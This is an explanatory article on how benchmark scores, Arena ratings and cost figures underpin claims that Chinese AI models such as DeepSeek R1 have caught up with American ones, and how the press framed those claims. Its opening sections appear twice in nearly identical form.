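# How claims that rival AI models have caught up affect markets, race narratives and policy

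## What does it mean to say that a rival AI model has caught up?

The AI models discussed here are computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built most of the strongest models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that matched a leading American model on published tests, and since then journalists, investors and officials have repeatedly asked whether China has caught up.

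Assessments of whether a rival has caught up can differ widely even when they are published weeks apart. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), published in April by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), says the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed". Two weeks later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, put the best Chinese model it had examined about eight months behind the leading American models. Both statements rest on real measurements, but they measure different things and express the results in different units.

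### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that evaluators give to different models to compare their scores. One common benchmark has 30 advanced high school mathematics problems, and another has 489 faults in real software for the model to repair. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Beijing company, defines the term by country, as a model with a higher estimated ability than any earlier model from the same country. By that definition, a Chinese model can be a frontier model and still be months behind the American frontier.

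Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or "weights". The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone can download and run the model. DeepSeek and Z.ai do this, and CAISI ran their models on servers it controlled. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model.

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run a model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which can be much cheaper than reaching the same level from scratch. Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell advanced chips, or the tools for making them, to China and some other countries. They are meant to limit Chinese compute, so claims about Chinese models soon become claims about whether the controls work.

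### Four meanings of "caught up"

Someone who says that a Chinese model has caught up may mean that it gets the same test scores, that it does real work equally well, that its developer is equally able to build the next model, or that China as a country is now as strong in AI. Evidence for any one of these is fairly weak evidence for the others.

Benchmark parity, meaning equal test scores, is the easiest kind of catching up to show, but it depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models scored 96% on 55 problems from a university-run mathematics contest. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and has kept private, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and the DeepSeek model 44%. The mathematics test is close to saturation, meaning that strong models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer separate them.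 Public tests are also open to contamination, because their questions may have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Some test questions are also invalid. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%.

Performance in real work is harder to establish. Z.ai claimed in June 2026 that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between those of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own uncontaminated test. PortBench is closer to real work than a quiz is, because the model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language and pass hidden checks. But it is still a benchmark, and employers also care about how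 models handle vague instructions and long projects, and about mistakes that nobody notices for a month. There is little public data comparing Chinese and American models on any of these.

The ability to build the next model depends a good deal on compute, and models with close scores can be trained with very different amounts of it. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, both appeared in July 2025. The research institute Epoch AI scored them at 145.3 and 147.4 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, with overlapping error ranges. It also estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training the Qwen model took about 4.8 × 10^24, roughly a hundred times fewer. This can be read as a sign that compute matters less than people thought, or that followers can reach a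 known level with relatively little compute while the company with a hundred times more is better placed to find the next level. The scores alone are not enough to tell which reading is right, and if the follower relied on distillation, its progress depends partly on having a leader to learn from.

National strength in AI covers more than how a country's models rank on leaderboards. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) divides it into computing power, models, research and applications. China and the United States lead on different measures. By the paper's figures, 83% of Chinese enterprises regularly use generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but American private investment in AI in 2023 was $67.2 billion, compared with China's $7.8 billion. According to The Next Web's (2026) report on the Stanford index, China accounts for 69.7% of the world's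 AI patent filings and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate.

### One gap, stated three ways

Even when two people agree on which test matters, they can describe the same result as a percentage, as a difference in rating points, or as a lag in months. The Stanford claim rests on ratings from Arena, a website where a visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

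expected win rate of the leader = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the leader's rating minus the follower's. If d is zero, the formula gives one half. For two models rated 1,500 and 1,460, d is 40, so the exponent is −0.1 and 10^(−0.1) is about 0.794. Dividing 1 by 1.794 gives 0.557, so voters should prefer the leader in about 56 comparisons out of 100.

The same 40 points are 2.7% of the lower-rated model's rating. The figures behind the Stanford headline are almost identical. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. Stanford HAI reported this 39-point difference as a lead of 2.7%.

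The percentage gap between two Arena ratings means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Arena adds 1,000 to every rating so that the numbers look like chess ratings, and calls this rescaling "purely cosmetic" in a post on its statistical method. Without the extra 1,000, two models rated 1,500 and 1,460 would be rated 500 and 460, and the gap between them would grow from 2.7% to 8.7%. If Arena added 10,000 instead, the gap would shrink to 0.4%. In each case, the 40-point difference would stay the same, and so would the 56% win rate it implies for the leader.

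A win rate of 56% is close, and the gap has narrowed a lot, at least in what people prefer when they read two answers side by side. According to Fortune (2026), the top American model had more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A model with a 300-point lead wins about 85% of comparisons. Visitors probably ask many questions that either model can handle, which pulls any win rate towards 50%.

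Converting a gap in points into months requires knowing how fast the leader is improving. The highest American rating on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a model 40 points behind is where the leader was a little over five months earlier. If the top rating had risen by only two points a month, the same gap would mean a lag of twenty months. Readers will likely form quite different pictures of the gap depending on whether they see "2.7%" or "five months", though both figures describe the same difference in ratings.

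Converting a gap in benchmark scores into months gives only a rough estimate. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, which it compared to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. On Epoch AI's own trend line, the frontier rises 14 points a year, so 8 points would take about seven months. Part of the discrepancy probably arises because frontier scores rise in jumps. If a closed model is the first to pass a given level and does so by a wide margin, a lag counted from that day starts later than a smooth trend line would put it. A lag in months measures how long ago the leader had an equivalent model, so it does not predict that the follower will reach today's leader after the same interval.

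### Item response theory

Arena's ratings need only votes. Combining many benchmarks into one scale is harder, because an average of percentages counts easy and hard questions equally and not every model has taken every test. CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method starts from a large grid of right and wrong answers and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A task that only the strongest models solve is probably hard, and a model that solves hard tasks is probably strong. Because each estimate depends on the other, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit the grid.

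In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by ten. Arena uses the same curve, but with a rival model in place of the task.

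Two models can score almost the same on one test and be far apart on another. Suppose the leader is 400 points ahead, which makes its odds of solving a given task ten times the follower's. If the follower solves an easy task 97% of the time, its odds are about 32 to 1. The leader's are then about 320 to 1, so it succeeds 99.7% of the time, a gap of less than three percentage points. If the follower solves a harder task 30% of the time, the leader solves it 81% of the time.

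Tests also differ in how sharply they separate models of similar ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* measures this with a number called the slope and compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and from 25% to 72% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. A writer can therefore make the gap between two models look small or large by choosing the test, even while reporting every score accurately.

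In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, how far the model seemed to have caught up depended on the tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, it looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On the tests CAISI had fixed in advance, some of them private, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about fourteen times the odds of solving any given task.

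Specialists are still debating how far to trust such scales. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran 18,000 simulated conditions built from six widely used benchmarks. They found that the classical ways of fitting the statistical model could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and that the faster ones could produce unreliable rankings when the set of AI models was small or unevenly spread. The warning is relevant to CAISI's May scale, which was fitted to 35 models, although the simplicity of CAISI's version probably helps. Its stated error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, is also tiny beside a gap of 460. I would be warier of small gaps. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models on another leaderboard and found enough noise in the overall scores to make it unclear when a ranking reflects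 a real difference. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 was five Arena points behind the top American model, which means the American model would be expected to win 50.7% of comparisons between the two.

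## What does it mean to say that a rival AI model has caught up?

The AI models discussed here are computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built most of the strongest ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched a leading American one on published tests, and since then journalists, investors and officials have repeatedly asked whether China has caught up.

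Assessments made only weeks apart can differ widely. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), published in April by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), stated that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed". About two weeks later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, put the best Chinese model it had examined about eight months behind the leading American models. Both statements rest on real measurements, but of different things and in different units.

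### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that evaluators give to different models to compare their scores. One common benchmark has 30 advanced high school mathematics problems, and another has 489 faults in real software for the model to repair. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Beijing company, defines the term by country, as a model with a higher estimated ability than any earlier model from the same country. By that definition, a Chinese frontier model can still be months behind the American frontier.

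Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers so that anyone can download and run the model. DeepSeek and Z.ai do this, and CAISI ran their models on servers it controlled. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model.

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run a model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, which can cost much less than reaching the same level from scratch. Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell advanced chips, or the tools for making them, to China and some other countries. Because the US uses these controls to limit China's compute, people can easily treat a claim about a Chinese model as a claim about whether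 the controls work.

### Four meanings of "caught up"

Someone who says a Chinese model has caught up may mean that it gets the same test scores, that it does real work equally well, that its developer is equally able to build the next model, or that China is now equally strong in AI. Evidence for any one of these is fairly weak evidence for the others.

Benchmark parity, meaning equal test scores, is the easiest kind of catching up to show, but it depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models scored 96% on 55 problems from a student mathematics contest, but on PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and the DeepSeek model 44%. The mathematics test is close to saturation, the point at which strong models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer separate them. Questions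 from public tests may also have entered a model's training data, a problem called contamination, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%.

Performance in real work is harder to establish. In June 2026, Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an uncontaminated test that CAISI built. PortBench resembles a job more than a quiz does, because the model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language and pass hidden checks. But employers also care about how a model handles vague instructions and long projects, and whether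 it makes mistakes that nobody notices for a month. Benchmarks measure little of that.

The ability to build the next model depends a good deal on compute, and models with similar scores can differ greatly in how much compute they were trained with. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, both appeared in July 2025. The research institute Epoch AI scored them at 145.3 and 147.4 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, with overlapping error ranges. It also estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations and training the Qwen model about 4.8 × 10^24, roughly a hundred times fewer. (Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative.) This could mean that compute matters less than people thought, or that followers can reach a known level with much less compute while the company with a hundred times more is better placed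 to find the next level. The scores alone don't settle which reading is right, and if the follower relied on distillation, its progress partly depends on having a leader to learn from.

National strength in AI is broader still. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) divides it into computing power, models, research and applications, and China and the United States lead in different areas. By the paper's figures, 83% of Chinese enterprises regularly use generative AI, against 65% of American ones, while private investment in AI in 2023 was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. The Next Web (2026), reporting on the Stanford index, credited China with 69.7% of the world's AI patent filings and nine times the American rate of installing industrial robots. A Chinese model taking first place on a leaderboard would not immediately change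 any of these figures.

### One gap, stated three ways

Even when two people agree on which test matters, they can describe the same result as a percentage, as a difference in rating points, or as a lag in months. The Stanford claim rests on ratings from Arena, a website where a visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

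expected win rate of the leader = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the leader's rating minus the follower's. If d is zero, the formula gives one half. For two models rated 1,500 and 1,460, d is 40, so the exponent is −0.1, and 10^(−0.1) is about 0.794. Dividing 1 by 1.794 gives 0.557, so voters should prefer the leader in about 56 of 100 comparisons.

The same 40 points are 2.7% of the follower's rating. Stanford HAI's headline figure, a 2.7% lead, came from nearly the same numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464, a difference of 39 points.

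That percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Arena adds 1,000 to every rating so that the numbers look like chess ratings, and in a post on its statistical method it calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic". Without the extra 1,000, the same votes would put the two models at 500 and 460, a gap of 8.7%. If Arena added 10,000 instead, the gap would be 0.4%. In every case the difference is 40 points, which means the leader wins 56% of the time.

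A win rate of 56% is close, and the gap has narrowed a lot, at least in what people prefer when they read two answers side by side. According to Fortune (2026), the top American model had more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000. With a 300-point gap, the leader wins about 85% of comparisons. Visitors probably ask many questions that either model can handle, which pulls any win rate towards one half.

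Converting a gap in points into months requires knowing how fast the leader is improving. The highest American rating on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of 98 points in thirteen months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a model 40 points behind the leader lags by a little over five months. Had the top rating risen by only two points a month, the same 40 points would be a lag of twenty months. Readers told that the gap is 2.7% will likely picture the two models quite differently from readers told that it is five months.

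Converting a capability gap into months gives only a rough estimate. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. It compared those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the frontier's trend of 14 points a year, as measured by Epoch AI, a gain of 8 points would take about seven months. Part of the discrepancy probably arises because frontier models improve in jumps. If a lag is counted from the day a closed model first passed a given level, and that model passed it by a wide margin, the count starts later than it would on a smooth trend line. A lag in months also shows only how long ago the leader had an equivalent model, and does not predict that the follower will match today's leader after the same interval.

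### Item response theory

Arena computes its ratings from votes alone. Combining many benchmarks into one scale is harder, because an average of percentages counts an easy question the same as a hard one, and not every model has taken every test. CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. It starts from a large grid of right and wrong answers and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A task that only the strongest models solve is probably hard, and a model that solves hard tasks is probably strong. Because each estimate depends on the other, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit the grid.

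In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. CAISI sets the scale so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by ten. Arena uses the same curve, with a rival model in place of the task.

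This explains how two models can tie on one test and be far apart on another. Suppose the leader is 400 points ahead, which makes its odds of solving a task ten times the follower's. On an easy task that the follower solves 97% of the time, the follower's odds are about 32 to 1 and the leader's are about 320 to 1, so the leader succeeds 99.7% of the time, a gap of under three percentage points. On a harder task that the follower solves 30% of the time, the leader succeeds 81% of the time.

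Tests also differ in how sharply they separate models of similar ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* measures this with a number called the slope and compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. A writer can therefore often make the gap between two models look small or large by choosing a particular test, without misreporting any scores.

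DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, on the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report. On CAISI's tests, which the agency had fixed in advance and some of which were private, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It scored 800 points to GPT-5.5's 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about fourteen times the odds of solving any given task.

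Specialists still debate how far to trust such scales. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 simulated conditions with settings from six widely used benchmarks. They found that the classical ways of fitting the statistical model could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and that the faster ones could produce unreliable rankings when the set of AI models was small or unevenly spread. The warning is relevant to CAISI's May scale, which was fitted to 35 AI models, although CAISI's version of the statistical model is simple, which probably helps. CAISI's stated error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, is also small compared with a gap of 460 points.

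Small gaps in score should be interpreted more cautiously. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was five Arena points behind the top American model, which implies that the American model would win 50.7% of head-to-head comparisons. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a different leaderboard and found substantial noise in the overall scores, enough to make it unclear when a ranking reflects a real difference.

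### From a test score to a consequence

A test score affects markets or laws only if someone turns it into a public claim, an investor or official believes the claim, the belief influences a decision, and the decision has consequences. The process can stop at any of these steps.

Claims that a rival has caught up often don't follow from the scores they cite, sometimes because the scores were misread. Stanford HAI found four companies, all American, within 25 Arena points of one another. A summary from UNU, the United Nations University, put Alibaba and DeepSeek within the same 25 points, when they were 54 and 79 points behind the leader. The Next Web compared a 2023 gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points with a 2026 gap of 2.7%, as though the gap had shrunk from one to the other. Qian and Liu trace the 17.5 to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That figure is a difference in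 the share of correct answers, while the 2.7% is a share of an Arena rating, so the two are not directly comparable.

An accurate claim can still lead readers to believe something other than what it states. Business Today (2026) reported the Stanford finding about chatbot preferences as the closing of a gap that American policymakers had "counted on" as a "strategic buffer", which shifts the subject to national security. Other readers will have known the scores for weeks and will learn nothing new.

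People may also believe a catch-up claim without basing their decisions on it. An official who already favoured looser or tighter chip rules may cite the claim to justify a decision they would have made anyway, so finding it in a speech is not enough to show that it influenced the decision. Even a decision that a claim did cause may have little effect if the chips reach the buyer by another route or the share price recovers within weeks.

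## What did DeepSeek claim in January 2025, and what did it show?

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released two models less than a month apart, and people often confuse its claims about them. DeepSeek-V3, released in late December 2024, is a general-purpose model that DeepSeek described as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, is V3 with further training to work through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek compared R1 with o1, OpenAI's model of the same type. The well-known training cost of about $6 million is for V3, not R1.

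Both models were open-weight, and DeepSeek also ran a free chatbot app. By 27 January the app was the top-rated free application in Apple's US store, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025). About a week later, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, listed it at the top of the British, American and Chinese charts.

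### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek set out its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from the base version of V3, which had learned only to continue text. The training software gave this model a question with a known answer, such as a competition mathematics problem, and had it write 16 attempts. A program then checked each final answer and gave the attempt a reward, which the software compared with the rewards of the other attempts:

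advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct. Ignoring a smaller check on formatting, a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then adjusts the model to make the steps in the correct attempts more likely. A question that the model always or never solves has no effect, because every attempt earns the average.

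Training of this kind raised the model's score on AIME, an American high school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training on readable examples and on general helpfulness to produce R1. The method depends on answers that a program can check. These are plentiful in mathematics and contest programming, the subjects in which R1 did best against o1.

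### R1 against o1

DeepSeek tested R1 on 20 benchmarks and had o1 scores for ten of them. The figures below are from a revision DeepSeek made to the paper after January, and the o1 scores are for the version dated 17 December 2024. All scores are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Subject | Test | o1 | R1 | R1's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 79.8 | +0.6 |
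| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 96.4 | 97.3 | +0.9 |
| Coding contests | LiveCodeBench | 63.4 | 65.9 | +2.5 |
| Coding contests | Codeforces rating | 2,061 | 2,029 | −32 |
| Software repair | SWE-bench Verified | 48.9 | 49.2 | +0.3 |
| Code editing | Aider-Polyglot | 61.7 | 53.3 | −8.4 |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 75.7 | 71.5 | −4.2 |
| General knowledge | MMLU | 91.8 | 90.8 | −1.0 |
| Obscure facts | SimpleQA | 47.0 | 30.1 | −16.9 |
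| Reading long passages | DROP | 90.2 | 92.2 | +2.0 |

R1 beat o1 on five tests and trailed it on five, but R1's leads were small. Its 0.6-point lead on AIME, which has 30 problems, amounts to less than a fifth of one problem. o1's largest lead was 17 points, on SimpleQA, where the older GPT-4o also beat R1 with 38.2%. On software repair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both R1 and o1 with 50.8%. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had done little of its new kind of training on software engineering because those tasks take so long to check.

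The comparison is also imperfectly controlled, because DeepSeek ran R1 itself but took o1's scores from official reports. It had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China. Differences of a point or less could easily come from the test set-up. To limit contamination, DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or answer. It conceded that this filter would miss paraphrases, and that tests published before 2024 might be contaminated.

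Evidence from outside the company was favourable, though. On 24 January R1 tied for first with o1 and an experimental Google model in the Arena ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers. Huan Sun of Ohio State University and her colleagues tested R1 on scientific tasks such as analysing data. Sun told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that R1 was not the most accurate model but was among the best at balancing ability with cost.

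When R1 came out, OpenAI had already built a better model than o1. It had announced o3 and a smaller version, o3-mini, in December 2024 but had released neither, so DeepSeek could not have tested them. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, eleven days after R1. R1 had therefore matched, on some tests, a model that OpenAI was selling, but not the strongest one it had built. An estimate of DeepSeek's lag based on the R1 paper alone would have been too low.

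DeepSeek was fairly open about other weaknesses. Nature published the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025. The paper reports that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators and that it overthought simple questions.

### What the $6 million paid for

The cost figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which counts chip hours (one chip running for one hour) on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market after the United States barred exports of the stronger A100 and H100 chips to China in October 2022. The main training run took 2,664,000 chip hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final stage, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, took 5,000. The total is 2,788,000 chip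 hours, which comes to $5,576,000 at $2 an hour.

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, for which 2,788,000 chip hours is about 57 days, so the $5.6 million is an estimate of what renting the chips for that time would have cost. DeepSeek noted that the figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. The figure also leaves out salaries and chips used for other work. In the final stage, V3 learned from the outputs of an existing model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 chip hours counted for that stage can hardly include training that model.

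The 2.8 million chip hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or piece of a word, a design called mixture of experts that greatly reduces the arithmetic. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a general formula that predicts about 2.5 million chip hours for such a model. The formula relies on the design described in DeepSeek's own report, so it can show that the hours fit the design but not how many hours the company actually used.

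DeepSeek's saving was still large. According to the figures in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the stronger H100, eleven times as many as DeepSeek used, for comparable or worse performance. This comparison is much fairer than one with OpenAI's costs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, but OpenAI has never published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether his figure covers the same things as DeepSeek's.

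DeepSeek's total spending is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how many chips the company has. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, said he believed it had 50,000 H100s, but Mercer and colleagues reported no evidence supporting his claim. At the same $2 an hour, renting 2,048 chips for a year would cost about $36 million, and renting 50,000 would cost about $880 million. These sums are not estimates of what DeepSeek spent, but they show how much an estimate could change depending on whether Wang was right.

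US officials and Nvidia later gave conflicting accounts of DeepSeek's chips. In a June 2025 Reuters report on CTV News, the officials said DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export controls began, and Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it also owned A100s, which it had used for preparatory experiments with a smaller model.

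The same September publication gave a cost for R1, which the January paper had not. DeepSeek estimated it at 147,000 H800 GPU hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000 and creating training examples took 5,000. This covers only the training added on top of V3. Training both models cost about $5.9 million in total, which still excludes the research that led to them.

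### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

On 29 January OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had. If they were right, R1's low cost depended partly on money OpenAI had already spent. In early February, Mercer and colleagues noted that no analysis or confirmation had followed OpenAI's statement.

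DeepSeek gave its fullest answer to the Nature paper's referees, telling them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that V3, like most models, had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-written answers. The revised R1 paper reports "a significant number" of answers from OpenAI models on those pages, from which V3 may have picked up knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek maintained that it had not included such text on purpose.

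DeepSeek's denial about reasoning is fairly credible. OpenAI did not let users see o1's raw reasoning, so outsiders had little of it to copy. Other researchers got similar effects without a stronger model to imitate. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology applied this kind of training to a small model, using only 8,000 mathematics problems, and raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 33.3%. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that such replications suggested DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's examples. Sun called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

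All of this concerns reasoning, but OpenAI's allegation was broader. R1 also learned from ordinary chat examples that DeepSeek reused from V3's later training, and DeepSeek's denials do not clearly cover those examples. Outsiders cannot check because DeepSeek has not published its training data. I think copying is unlikely to explain R1's mathematics scores, but it remains possible that DeepSeek deliberately used some of OpenAI's answers elsewhere.

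### Which claims held

DeepSeek's claims that R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, and that a model can learn to reason from checkable answers alone, held up. Sun said that almost all the work on this kind of training in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. DeepSeek's figure for V3's chip hours also looks sound, though only DeepSeek has the records.

The $5.6 million figure was accurate but widely misread. DeepSeek partly encouraged this by repeatedly stressing the low cost in the V3 report, although it stated what the figure excluded right after giving it. Fortune reported that DeepSeek had spent $5.6 million "developing" its model and contrasted this with the billions that American companies had invested in AI, which compares one training run with the spending of an industry. Almost two years later, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, was still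 giving $6 million as the cost of the model that rivalled the best American ones. That is about right for the final training runs of V3 and R1 together, but DeepSeek had published no cost for R1 in January. Its comparison of R1 with o1 was also easy to misread, because the mathematics scores alone did not show that R1 scored 17 points lower on factual questions.

DeepSeek's papers compared particular models on particular tests. Commentators drew the broader conclusions that people associate with the release, that China had caught up and that advanced chips no longer mattered much. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said nearly the opposite about chips in 2024. He told an interviewer that money had never been the company's problem, but the bans on shipping advanced chips were.

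## How did the news turn model releases into "China has caught up"?

DeepSeek's R1 paper compared one Chinese model with one American model on ten tests, and R1 won half of them. By the end of January 2025, investors and reporters had turned this into a comparison between China and the United States. Most of the facts they cited were accurate, and the exaggeration came largely from how they combined them.

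### The "Sputnik moment"

American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment" online. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, many others also treated the release as a worrying sign of Chinese competition, and much of the press told the story "through a geopolitical lens".

The metaphor moved the subject from a model to a country, which the scores did not require. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, read the same results differently. AllSides, a website that compares how American outlets cover a story, quoted him as saying that "open source models are surpassing proprietary ones", and that this was not a case of China surpassing the United States. R1 was both Chinese and open-weight, so its scores were compatible with either reading. (LeCun's employer also published open-weight models.)

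The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, the British defence think tank RUSI recalls how President Eisenhower argued in 1958 that a lasting gap would threaten American leadership and national security, and how the government set up NASA shortly afterwards. Calling something a Sputnik moment therefore also suggests that Washington should respond on a similar scale.

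The Sputnik comparison describes the technology poorly, because the United States had no satellite in orbit in October 1957, whereas OpenAI was already selling a model about as good as R1 when R1 came out. It describes American surprise better. Malik (2025) argued in an Observer column, *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, that the analogy showed less about DeepSeek "than about American neuroses". Zhou (2025) wrote in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, in *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, that the label came from Western media's "penchant for dramatizing events".

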